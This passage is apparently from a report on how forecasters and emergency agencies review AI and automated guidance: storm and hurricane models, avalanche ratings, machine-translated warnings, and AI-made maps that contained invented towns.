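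Explanations seem to help when they make checking quicker. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people choose the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit, because tracing a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. In easier mazes, where people could check the answer themselves with little effort, the highlighting made no clear difference. Explanations that were harder to follow also helped less. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, which fits the chemical-plant results fairly well.

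Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued the same year that few real tasks resemble a maze. Most explanations show what the model relied on, which doesn't prove that the answer is right. A circle around the part of a storm that raised the tornado probability would save a forecaster from searching the whole image and might reveal that the model had responded to bad data, but it couldn't show that a tornado was on the ground. A list of 30 weighted variables probably wouldn't shorten the search or reveal bad data.

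### An 80 percent tornado probability

Suppose a forecaster sees a small patch of rotation on radar, and a model gives the storm an 80 percent chance of producing a tornado. Suppose also that this figure is well calibrated, so that 80 of every 100 storms given the same chance produce one.

The forecaster first has to avoid counting the rotation twice. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. If rotation like this is three times as common in storms that produce tornadoes as in those that don't, a forecaster who treats it as fresh evidence will triple the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 percent. But the model has already used the rotation, so the probability is still 80 percent. A call from someone who can see a funnel cloud would be new evidence and could justify the increase. Signs in the image that the model can't use would also be new evidence, and could raise or lower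 the probability.

The agency can show the probability before the image, after it, or only on request. The times here are guesses for illustration:

| When the probability appears | Error it invites | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| First | Releasing a false warning because the image seems to confirm it | About 5 seconds to read the number |
| Last | Sticking to a first impression and holding back a sound warning | Up to a minute to judge the image unaided |
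| On request | Never asking about the storm one has misjudged | About 10 seconds per request |

Showing the model's probability before the radar image is risky if the rotation isn't real. Weather radar can register very fast winds as blowing the opposite way, and the software that corrects this sometimes makes mistakes that leave a false patch of rotation. A forecaster who has just read "80 percent" will probably look for rotation and find it, whereas one who started with the image might have asked whether the winds around it made sense.

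If the forecaster sees the model's number last, they might already have put the chance of a tornado at 30 percent. Weighting the two figures as the pathologists did would give about 52 percent, enough for a warning if the office's threshold is 50. A forecaster who acted like the veterinary radiologists would usually stay at 30 and not warn, although four in five such storms produce a tornado. Forecasters in Pittsburgh already consult AI guidance last.

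With an average lead time of about nine minutes, a one-minute check is short enough for a moderate hazard under the earlier estimates, but too long for a deadly one, where the longest useful check was 23 seconds. A forecaster who has been watching the storm all along has already made the judgement, so loses almost no time.

Hiding the model's number until someone asks for it saves time on easy cases and keeps the screen clear on a busy night. But people ask when they feel unsure, and a forecaster who is confidently wrong, or is looking at a different storm, has no reason to. Those who do ask may still not read the number critically. In the first flight-planning case, nine of the ten pilots who had to request a route flew the one they were given.

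None of these orders lasts long in practice, because the radar scans the storm again within minutes and the model updates its figure. The forecaster can judge the first image without seeing the model's output, but by the second image they have already seen the 80 percent figure. An agency that wanted another independent judgement would need to ask a colleague who hadn't seen it.

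## What do forecasters do with automated guidance?

Forecasters call model output "guidance" when they receive it as advice, and those in the United States have used it since the late 1950s. They seldom accept or reject all of it. In the most detailed trials of automated guidance for severe storms, forecasters let the software outline the storms but replaced most of its probabilities and wrote their own explanations. Everyday forecasting shows signs of too much reliance on guidance and at least one clear case of too little. People now find it very hard to improve on the best models.

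### Four years of trials in Oklahoma

From 2014 to 2017, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, invited forecasters to its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma to try a possible replacement for today's storm warnings. Forecasters issued an outline that moved with the storm, instead of a fixed polygon, and included a probability that could change over time. Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018) describe the trials in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*.

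The trials ran for three weeks each year. Forecasters worked on live storms and on recorded storms replayed as if live. From 2015, emergency managers used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens. The paper's total of 30 forecasters includes three who returned in 2017, so 27 different people took part.

Most of the guidance came from ProbSevere, a statistical model that combines radar, satellite and weather-model data to estimate the chance that a storm will soon produce large hail, damaging wind or a tornado. It outlined each storm on the map and updated the outline about every two minutes. Forecasters could accept its forecast for a storm, reject it or change parts of it. They could also use a slider to hide some or all of the model's probabilities (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016, *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance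 in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed*).

After watching people work this way in 2015, the researchers settled on four levels of automation, a simplified version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

| Level | Storm outline | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster draws it | Forecaster supplies it |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster draws or adjusts it | Software supplies at least part of it |
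| 3. Automated geometry | Software draws and updates it | Forecaster changes at least part of it |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software draws and updates it | Software supplies it |

"Everything else" means the storm's speed and direction, the uncertainty in both, the trend in its probability, and a written discussion. Forecasters wanted to move a storm between levels as it strengthened or weakened. They tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones. They therefore focused on the storms where a mistake would do the most harm, but the trials provide little evidence of how the software would handle a dangerous storm alone.

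### Advisories unless a forecaster decides otherwise

In 2015, forecasters issued only probabilities, but the emergency managers' standing plans call for particular actions when the Weather Service issues a warning. The managers therefore tried to guess from the probabilities whether each storm would have had a warning.

The researchers therefore brought back yes-or-no messages in 2016. Every storm that ProbSevere outlined became an advisory by default, and a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning. Karstens and colleagues wanted to keep expert judgement behind warnings, as people expect, while letting the software cover the many storms too weak to need one.

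This arrangement falls between approval and supervision. If the forecaster did nothing, the storm kept its advisory. So if a forecaster overlooked a dangerous storm, the public would still get an advisory, though not the stronger warning. A false detection would also produce only an advisory.

About two thirds of the messages that forecasters issued in 2016 and 2017 were warnings. For individual forecasters, the share ranged from about 50 to 95 percent. They didn't all work on the same storms, which explains some of the variation, but some of it is probably due to different ideas of what deserves a warning.

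In 2016, the researchers also asked forecasters to choose a probability that would mark the edge of each warning. The choices varied widely, and high thresholds had odd results. In one example, a threshold of 80 percent shrank the warning to a small patch some way ahead of the storm and delayed its start until after the forecaster had issued it. In 2017, the researchers dropped this task and made each warning cover the whole area at risk.

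### Why forecasters kept tornadoes for themselves

For tornadoes, the 2015 software suggested a forecast wherever it detected strong rotation on radar, which produced far too many suggestions. Forecasters ended up deleting them and starting again, and they recommended that people keep creating tornado forecasts by hand.

Forecasters could usually manage the work. The trials suggested that one forecaster could maintain four or five storm outlines at once. Another analysis, which Karstens and colleagues cite, looked at the largest number of tornado warnings that Weather Service offices had in effect at once. The peak was four or fewer in about 93 percent of cases and five or fewer in 97 percent. The remaining cases include the big outbreaks, when forecasters would most need help and would have had the least practice with the automated tools.

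Forecasters had a different problem with ProbSevere, which could lose track of storms when they merged or split. A storm's outline might vanish or come back under a new number, losing the storm's history. In 2015, forecasters took over the outlines themselves when this happened, which added to their workload. The researchers later changed the software so that a storm the forecaster had edited stayed on the screen, and the forecaster could attach its history to the new outline. A better tracking method in 2017 seemed to make these tracking failures much rarer.

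### What forecasters accepted and what they changed

Karstens and colleagues counted how often forecasters used each level when the software had a forecast to offer:

- In 2015, they made about 60 percent of these forecasts fully by hand, and split the rest between levels 2 and 3.
- In 2016, they used the automated outlines (level 3) for more than 80 percent.
- In 2017, they used the levels somewhat more evenly but still preferred level 3.

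The researchers attribute this to changes in the tools. ProbSevere itself changed little over these years, so the trend is not good evidence of growing trust in the model. The software's design may also have inflated the 2016 figure. That year's version still displayed the controls for reshaping an outline when the automatic setting was on, but discarded the changes when the forecaster issued the forecast, so the level 3 count probably includes some forecasts from people who had tried to draw their own outline.

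When forecasters worked with the software at levels 2 and 3, they changed the outline in only 10 to 20 percent of forecasts, the speed or direction in 40 to 50 percent, and the written discussion and probability trend in more than 80 percent. Their use of the model's first-guess probability for a storm rose from about 5 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2017, after the software began to predict how the probability would change instead of assuming a steady decline.

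So most forecasters trusted the software to follow a storm but not to judge how dangerous it was. A more charitable explanation is that, by 2017, the researchers had defined the probability as the forecaster's own confidence that the hazard would occur. Forecasters therefore had good reason to enter their own number, even if they thought the model's was sensible.

The emergency managers would probably have approved of how the forecasters spent their effort. In a 2017 survey, all six rated the forecaster's discussion 10 out of 10 for importance. They rated the probability as less important than the discussion, the storm's arrival time or the forecaster's stated confidence. Automated outlines also helped with arrival times, because the software could update a storm's position more often than a busy person.

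These figures come from software logs of what forecasters did and from the one survey question, so they don't measure whether forecasters caught errors. A forecaster who replaced a 70 percent probability with 40 percent may have corrected a mistake or made one, and the logs would show the same change in either case.

### Comparing the automated forecasts with the human ones

An earlier paper on the 2014 trial, *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015), compared forecasts with the observed weather. In two hailstorm cases, forecasters' new probability forecasts were more skilful than conventional warnings.

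The same work compared automated forecasts with human ones, and neither was clearly better. According to Karstens and colleagues, the automated guidance had the potential to give better-calibrated probabilities, and it covered less area where nothing happened. But it scored worse than the human forecasts on the Weather Service's usual measures.

Those measures suit yes-or-no warnings, so to score a probability with them, a researcher has to pick a cut-off and treat every probability above it as a warning. In this trial, the scores got worse as the cut-off rose. The scoring method may therefore explain some of the automated forecasts' poor results.

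A later check against storm reports found that ProbSevere's forecast areas and official warnings had similar hit rates at the same lead times. The check used only the automated areas that contained a report or lay nearest to one, so it did not measure how many false warnings the software would have produced by itself, which is what a forecaster deciding whether to upgrade an advisory most needs to know.

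### Later guidance that learns from data

In spring 2022, the testbed ran a better-controlled trial of machine-learning guidance, which Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*. Two groups used the same experimental forecasting system to issue one-hour outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind, but only one group also had the machine-learning guidance. That group's outlooks scored better on several measures for all three hazards. But its members weren't significantly more confident and reported looking at more products. Some found that charts explaining the guidance helped them understand it but added to their work.

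That is good evidence that guidance can improve a forecaster's product. It doesn't show how often the forecasters spotted bad guidance, since a group could improve on average while still following some of it.

The Storm Prediction Center, the Weather Service's national centre for severe storms, now has machine-learning models for tornadoes, hail, severe wind and wildfires. In *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026) report that moving such models into operations revealed several problems that may have made forecasters slower to adopt them. Karstens and colleagues had already suggested one cause: forecasters normally learn how far to trust guidance by watching it succeed and fail on real storms, but they can't see the past cases from which a model derived its probabilities.

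### "Meteorological cancer"

The opposite worry, that forecasters rely too much on guidance, is much older. In 1977, Leonard Snellman ran scientific services for the Weather Service's western region. Forecasters there received local forecasts of rain, temperature and cloud from Model Output Statistics (MOS), a set of equations applied to a weather model's results. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Snellman (1977) complained that a forecaster could come to work, put the guidance into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. He called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

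He put much of the blame on incentives. When a forecaster departed from the guidance, managers usually criticised a wrong forecast but seldom praised a right one. A forecaster treated this way is safest copying the guidance, even when it isn't the best forecast. An approver who expects more blame for overruling a model than for following it has the same incentive.

Snellman had only tentative evidence that over-reliance had made forecasts worse, as he admitted. Chicago's forecasts became slightly less accurate over six years and then recovered. National forecasts of surface weather maps stopped improving after 1969, which could mean that forecasters had become complacent, or only that the guidance had stopped improving and they had got all they could out of it.

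His more persuasive evidence comes from the western region, where managers began in December 1975 to compare each office's rain probabilities with the MOS probabilities, rank the offices by how much they had improved on the guidance, and send them the results every week. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking since MOS arrived in 1972. That winter it grew again, and for the later forecast periods it was larger than in any previous year. If the same forecasters could do that much better with the same guidance once someone was checking, they had probably been deferring to it more than they needed to.

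But this was one winter with no comparison region. The weather may have suited the forecasters that year, and MOS was already fairly weak in the West. Snellman was also trying to persuade his superiors to keep people in the job.

Between March and September 1976, seven offices compared human and MOS forecasts for 16 airport locations. Forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of the times when cloud came down below 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11 percent. Forecasters also predicted about a third of the times when visibility fell below three miles, and MOS predicted 13 percent. Snellman doesn't discuss how often the forecasters predicted low cloud that never came, so part of their advantage may have come from predicting it more often. The Weather Service's official scoring system rated the two about equal, because it gave too little weight to the rare conditions that matter most to pilots.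 An agency that judged the people who approve its alerts by average accuracy could make the same mistake and conclude that they added nothing.

Nearly fifty years later, few studies have directly measured over-reliance among forecasters. The simulator and medical studies show that skilled people are prone to it, and forecasters probably are too. But most of the evidence from forecasting itself is like Snellman's, a drop in accuracy that could have more than one cause.

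### The tornado signal that Pittsburgh dismissed

In May 2024, forecasters at the Weather Service's Pittsburgh office saw that an AI model called Nadocast gave a roughly 3 to 5 percent chance of tornadoes south-west of the city in two days' time. The odds seemed to rise as the day approached. Morrison, reporting for Pittsburgh's Public Source, quotes the office's science officer, Matthew Kramar, as saying this was hundreds of times the average chance. The forecasters examined the underlying weather data, found nothing worrying, and decided the model must be wrong.

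Three tornadoes struck on 11 May. Six days later the model again indicated a small chance, and six tornadoes followed. Kramar thinks in hindsight that the office probably should have issued some kind of alert.

The forecasters checked the model's output against the raw data, as an approver should, and rejected it because they couldn't find the reason for it. This is sensible with most guidance, but when a model can detect patterns that forecasters can't, their failure to find a reason is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

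The case is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. If 4 percent was the right figure, about 24 in 25 such signals would come to nothing, and people tend to forget those days. To know whether the office was wrong to dismiss the signal, one would have to count every day on which Nadocast gave a similar figure. A 4 percent chance doesn't justify telling people to take shelter, but it could easily justify an extra forecaster on shift or a call to emergency managers, which waste little if nothing happens.

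Kramar now looks at an AI map after finishing his own analysis. If the map matches his analysis, he feels more confident, and if it doesn't, he asks himself why. This order protects him from anchoring on the AI map, but the veterinary radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed their answers afterwards, and a forecaster could ask why and still stick to the original view. Agreement may also justify less confidence than Kramar feels if he and the AI have both relied on the same weather model.

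Knowing the model better doesn't remove the hard decisions. On 6 June of a later year, the singer Morgan Wallen cancelled a stadium concert in Pittsburgh because of the threat of severe weather. Six tornadoes touched down that day, but south of the city and hours before the concert was due to start. The regional forecast was right, but it wasn't enough to decide whether to hold a concert at one stadium that evening.

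### Do forecasters still improve on the models?

For much of the computer era, forecasters clearly improved on automated guidance. In 2014, David Novak and colleagues published an evaluation of forecasts from the Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center, where forecasters start with guidance and edit it. For rain of at least an inch in the coming day, the forecasters had improved on the two main American models by 20 to 40 percent over two decades, and on the European model by 5 to 15 percent. They also improved on temperature forecasts from Model Output Statistics (MOS), generally by a large amount when they changed the guidance by 8°F or more.

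Those large edits are perhaps the best evidence that forecasters can recognise when guidance is badly wrong. If they had simply been overconfident, their largest changes should have worsened the forecasts most.

But the study also compared the forecasters with the best automated product available at about the same time, a group of model runs with known biases removed. The forecasters didn't beat it for either rain or maximum temperature. Whether people "add value" therefore depends heavily on which model they are compared with. A forecaster may improve on raw output by correcting biases that a statistical program could also correct.

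Results are similar for severe storms. McCloskey, in a student paper on the Storm Prediction Center, cites a 2020 study in which a machine-learning model's next-day hail probabilities were at least as good as the centre's human forecasts. McCloskey concluded that forecasters could still contribute by considering variables the model didn't use. A person may also notice when conditions are too unusual for the model to handle well.

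People may still be better than AI at predicting tornadoes in the next few minutes. Jim Kurdzo of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who helped train an AI model on thousands of radar images, told Morrison that meteorologists still do better than any single model. He expects AI to help most when a forecaster is following several dangerous storms and misses a less obvious one. The National Weather Service's training for new forecasters supports that division of work. *Humans in the Warning Process* says human factors caused 64 percent of the errors in a set of severe-weather events that went wrong, though this figure leaves out any errors that people prevented. The training also describes signs of overload, such as failing to examine storms or letting warnings lapse.

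Forecasters disagree about how automation will change their work. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) accept that automated tools may surpass human skill, and ask whether editing an automated forecast counts as forecasting. They expect people to remain involved, mainly in communicating forecasts and helping others make decisions. Most of these writers are meteorologists with an obvious interest in that answer, but the emergency managers in Oklahoma also valued the forecaster's explanation above everything else.

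### The hurricane centre and Google's model

The National Hurricane Center in Miami has to decide how to use a model that may be better than its own forecasters. It began using AI models in its operations in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine the forecasts of several models, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

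The centre's older models solve the equations of physics to predict how the atmosphere will change. DeepMind's model also starts from current conditions, but it predicts what comes next using patterns learned from past weather. Forecasters can look at many of its forecasts, each made from slightly different starting conditions, and see how much they differ.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center came to trust DeepMind's model quickly. In October 2025, they predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1 with 80 mph winds. The centre had never made such a forecast before, and Melissa struck Jamaica at Category 5 about three days later. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the forecasters cited the model as a reason for their confidence that Melissa would strengthen so fast. Wallace Hogsett,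 the centre's science and operations officer, warned against judging any model by one storm.

A year later they relied on it more. For Hurricane Isaias in autumn 2026, forecasters kept their predictions close to DeepMind's from the start, while the physics-based models disagreed and generally showed a weaker storm on a different path. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, said they did this because of the model's consistency and its record so far. Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2, as the forecasters had predicted, while conventional models had at first shown it heading towards Louisiana.

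It was a good decision, but a forecaster who follows a model this closely provides little independent check on it. An AI model is also harder to check than a physics-based one. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the centre, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters don't know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. They can judge it by its past results, but they can't tell from those which storm it will get wrong.

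### Is the official forecast still the best one?

Hogsett maintains that it is. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), he argues that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That was a fair description of most past seasons, but it is hard to reconcile with recent results:

| Period | What the forecasts were of | Result |
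|---|---|---|
| 2025 season | Track | DeepMind's model was the top performer, and the official forecast changed least from one run to the next |
| 2025 season | Intensity | DeepMind's model was best at most lead times, with the official forecast second |
| 2026, to 6 September | Track | DeepMind's model beat the official forecast and all other public guidance |

The 2025 track result comes from ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026), which summarises the centre's verification report. The Miami broadcaster Local 10 published the other two results in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) and *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The 2026 figures are from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, and cover only the period before Isaias.

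The forecasters could see DeepMind's output while they worked, so their departures from it seem, on average, to have made the forecast slightly less accurate. In 2025, this was partly because nobody knew in advance which model would turn out best. That explanation is weaker for 2026, when the same model led again.

Blending models may account for much of the rest. Suppose two models each miss a storm's position by a typical 100 miles, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging them cuts the typical error to about 71 miles, which is why forecasters have long trusted a blend over any single model. But if a new model typically misses by only 50 miles, averaging it equally with one of the old ones gives an error of about 56 miles, which is worse than using the new model alone. Giving the new model four fifths of the weight reduces the error to about 45 miles. A forecaster who keeps weighting models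 equally can therefore lose accuracy, even though including the older model at a lower weight still helps.

Average error also doesn't measure everything forecasters do. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists study live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. A county that has started an evacuation needs a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. A steadier official forecast may justify losing a few miles of accuracy, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

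In 2025, the official forecasts had smaller track errors than the recent five-year average at every lead time. Their intensity errors were significantly larger than usual, in a season with three Category 5 hurricanes, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) in the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*. Hogsett believes that removing experts would put lives at greater risk. That may be true for interpreting the forecast and deciding whom to warn, but the track figures don't support it for predicting where the storm will go.

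### Avalanche danger in Switzerland

Swiss avalanche forecasters have done more to compare their forecasts with a model's. The Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research in Davos rates the avalanche danger in each region on a five-level scale. Its forecasters usually have hours to prepare a bulletin, so time pressure explains little of the result.

In 2022, Cristina Pérez-Guillén and colleagues trained two models to predict this rating for dry snow, using more than 20 years of weather measurements and computer simulations of the snowpack. Nobody can measure a danger level directly, so the researchers used the judgement of trained observers in the field as part of their test. The models were right 72 to 78 percent of the time. The official forecasts agreed with the observers' assessments about 76 percent of the time.

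One of the models was trained on forecasters' past published ratings, so it partly reproduced their judgement. When a model is both trained and tested on human ratings, agreement between them doesn't show whether either is right.

Frank Techel and colleagues later avoided this problem by testing forecasts against actual avalanches. Over two winters, they measured how well automated predictions and human forecasts distinguished places and days with avalanches from those without. The two did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the models were ready for systematic use alongside the forecasters. They didn't examine how either performed in particular events.

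That leaves open whether the forecasters and the model are wrong on the same days, which is what an agency would most want to know before letting the model publish alone. If they are wrong on different days, every disagreement is a reason to check the forecast again, and the forecaster may be worth keeping even if they are no better than the model.

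## Can a reviewer catch errors in alerts that AI has written or translated?

A reviewer who knows the facts and reads the language can catch many errors in AI-written alerts, but agencies often have no such reviewer on duty when an alert has to go out. Text is also harder to check than a detection. The forecasters in Oklahoma could compare a storm's outline with the radar image, but a finished sentence doesn't show the data behind it.

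Suppose a language model drafts "Flooding is likely along Mill Creek by 6 p.m. Move to higher ground." The alert would read just as smoothly if it named the wrong creek or if the flooding was actually expected by 4 p.m. A person's careless writing is sometimes a sign of factual errors, but a language model writes fluently whether or not its facts are right. So the reviewer has to look up each fact separately, which takes longer than reading the alert and is easy to skip when the draft seems fine.

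Missing information is probably harder to notice than a wrong fact. A reviewer has to know what an alert should contain to notice that it doesn't tell people what to do, much as Beck's participants had to know the rules to spot a figure that broke them.

An approver who can't read Vietnamese can check that the numbers in a Vietnamese alert match the English version, but can't tell whether it tells people to leave or to stay indoors.

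### How the Weather Service translates its warnings

The National Weather Service began its AI translation programme in 2021. About 26 million people in the United States speak limited English, according to GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026). By December 2025, about a quarter of the service's forecast offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part, with translations in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. A poster by the programme's team, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (2026), gives "up to 12 languages", which is hard to reconcile with GAO's count of five unless the service has added many since.

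Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe how the service adapted software from a company called LILT. They started with hurricane products that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had translated into Spanish between 2017 and 2020. In a nine-month pilot, the software then learned from corrections:

1. The software drafted a translation, and a bilingual forecaster edited it. After each edit, the software reconsidered the rest of the sentence.
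2. A second reviewer refined the text and marked each sentence as reviewed.
3. The software stored the reviewed sentences and reused them whenever the same English sentence came up again, so forecasters could concentrate on the new ones.

LILT's linguists also cleaned up the San Juan archive. They removed more than 9,000 problems, such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms, from about 44,000 sentences. Many came from minor human errors or changes in the office's preferences. They also replaced *tronada*, San Juan's word for a thunderstorm, because Cuban and Mexican staff didn't recognise it. Professional translators and bilingual meteorologists still correct a selection of translations during certain months, chosen to cover different seasons, regions and hazards.

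The software saved the San Juan forecasters a lot of time:

| Product | By hand | With the software, 2022 | With the software, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

Translating a warning with the AI system takes 5 to 7 minutes, including a bilingual forecaster's work. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* quotes Trujillo-Falcón as saying that the AI system completes a translation in that time, which makes it sound as if the software works alone. Without a person, the process takes about one minute, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

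In the pilot, forecasters had an hour to edit a translation before the system published it automatically, so they had a veto, but publication did not require their approval. An hour is reasonable for an outlook covering several days but too long for a tornado warning, where even a five-minute check would use more than half of the average lead time.

For urgent warnings, the Weather Service uses a LILT tool called Instant Translate, which produces the text without human oversight. The programme's reported accuracy scores, 95 percent in 2022 and 99 percent in 2023, don't cover these translations, because LILT calculates the scores by comparing the model's predicted words with a human editor's choices.

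The alternative to an unchecked translation is often no translation. Officials from two of the service's regional offices told GAO that only AI could translate its products effectively in real time, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Otherwise, an office would need a speaker of each language on duty at all hours. For someone who reads no English, an awkwardly worded warning is much better than no warning, but one that sends them the wrong way is worse than none.

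Correcting the models also costs money. After the contract lapsed for about three weeks in 2025, the Weather Service signed a new one worth about $600,000 a year, down from $1 million. The lower funding limits how much it can update the models. GAO recommended a new plan with measurable goals. The Weather Service's parent agency agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Translating the translation back

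Software can translate the foreign text back into English so that an English-speaking reviewer can read it. The Weather Service does this automatically, using a separate model that hasn't had the Service's weather training, and then scores how closely the result matches the original. A dashboard uses the scores to show which products and languages need retraining. The scores help with later warnings more than with the one people have just received.

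Back-translation should be good at exposing omissions, since a sentence missing from the Spanish will usually be missing from the new English version too. It is much less reliable for wording. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of "Tropical Weather Outlook":

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine's translation match the human one? | Exactly | No |
| Back-translation | "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" | "Tropical weather forecast" |
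| Score for similar meaning (above 0.7 is good) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Score for edits needed (below 30 is good, above 70 is bad) | 200 | 33 |

Four of the five scoring methods in the paper rated the French above the Spanish, although only the Spanish was identical to the human translation. The example was chosen to illustrate how the methods behave, and the paper warns that some give misleadingly low scores to short phrases. The example still shows that a reviewer could reject a good translation because of a clumsy back-translation.

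Facebook's automatic translation made a similar mistake in 2024. The Hurricane Center had posted about Hurricane Beryl in Spanish, correctly using *marejada ciclónica* for "storm surge", and Facebook translated the phrase into English as "cyclonic dizziness". An approver who relied on that translation would have held back a correct warning.

Back-translation can also make a weak translation look fine. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, where many people spoke only Spanish. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the local Spanish-language radio station broadcast the warning, but a literal translation failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. In 2022 the Weather Service was using *aviso*, which Spanish speakers found less urgent than *alerta* or *emergencia*. Software could translate *aviso* back into "warning", and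 an English-speaking reviewer would see no difference from the original.

The translated products carry a disclaimer, in the reader's language, that they may contain errors and that the English text is the authorised version. The disclaimer is honest, but it doesn't help people who can't read English.

### Invented towns and a doubtful hurricane map

In January 2026, the Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and suggested that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts. Neither town exists. The service confirmed to The Washington Post that a local office had used AI to make the base map (Mellen, *‘Whata Bod’*).

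The service's statement doesn't identify anyone who reviewed the map. The service posted the map on a Saturday and removed it on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it, so a reporter's questions may have prompted the correction. The service described the correction as quick. Staff may well have checked the wind figures without checking whether the towns were real, since people don't expect a base map to be new each time.

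The Alabama case came in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias. A county emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. A meteorologist noticed the error and telephoned Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Myers described the case to Bittle (2026), who reported it in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

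Myers said the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". She mentioned no reviewer other than the manager. He was unlikely to catch the mistake because he was judging whether the graphic made his point, and it did. The story is second-hand, and Myers didn't say what was wrong with the wind forecast or whether anyone acted on it.

A third case may not involve AI. In May 2026, DeKalb County, Georgia, sent news organisations a map of suspected arson sites with roads in the wrong places and garbled letters in a street name. *Is it AI?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the county's mapping department was not involved and made a correct version only after reporters asked questions. The interim fire chief thought somebody had taken the image from Google. Pascal Van Hentenryck, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech,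 told the newspaper that people tend to trust an annotated map because it looks like a person made it.

In all three cases, the public could see the mistake before the agency corrected it, though nobody counts the bad maps that reviewers stopped. Someone who knew the area, or software that compared every label with a list of real places, could easily have caught the garbled names, but catching the error in the Alabama graphic would have required a meteorologist.

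The Weather Service is looking at automatic checks. The programme for a workshop run by its parent agency, NOAA (2026), lists a talk on automating the evaluation of language models, whose title begins "'Looks Good to Me' Doesn't Clear the Bar".

### Why agencies want AI to write alerts

Most emergency management agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, Bittle reports, but Myers and most other experts think that many state and local staff already do. AI is attractive partly because officials often write alerts badly, using jargon and leaving out information that the public needs. PreventionWeb, a UN-run website on disaster risk, gives the example of an alert from a simulated county that told people to "Monitor EAS and local media for further instruction." Many people wouldn't know that EAS stands for Emergency Alert System.

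Some of the worst alerts described earlier left out information people needed. Los Angeles County's evacuation warning didn't name the fire, and Valencia's flood alert didn't tell people to go upstairs. A language model might have supplied both details, or at least prompted staff to add them. It could also turn one set of facts into short and long phone alerts, a broadcast message and a social media post, which staff otherwise have to write separately during an emergency.

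Few experiments have tested whether the public responds better to AI wording. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas ran AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements about emergency preparedness. The AI versions caused more concern, while the human versions made people feel safer, according to Texas Connect (2025). It isn't obvious which is better, because concern could get people to move when a flood is coming but might only upset them when they just need to store some water. The researchers measured the response by clicks, comments and likes, which are a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the two audiences may have differed.

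*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI, and trusted warnings most when the two agreed. The experiments compared who sent the warning, so they don't show whether people would respond differently to a government warning that AI had drafted. Neither project tested whether a reviewer would catch a mistake in the draft.

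### Free text or a template

The Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but it doesn't use its AI translations for the Spanish ones. Wireless carriers support only certain characters, so the service worked with two other federal agencies on templates that use only those characters, according to GAO findings reported in Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says*. The stated reason for the templates is technical, but they are also much easier to check.

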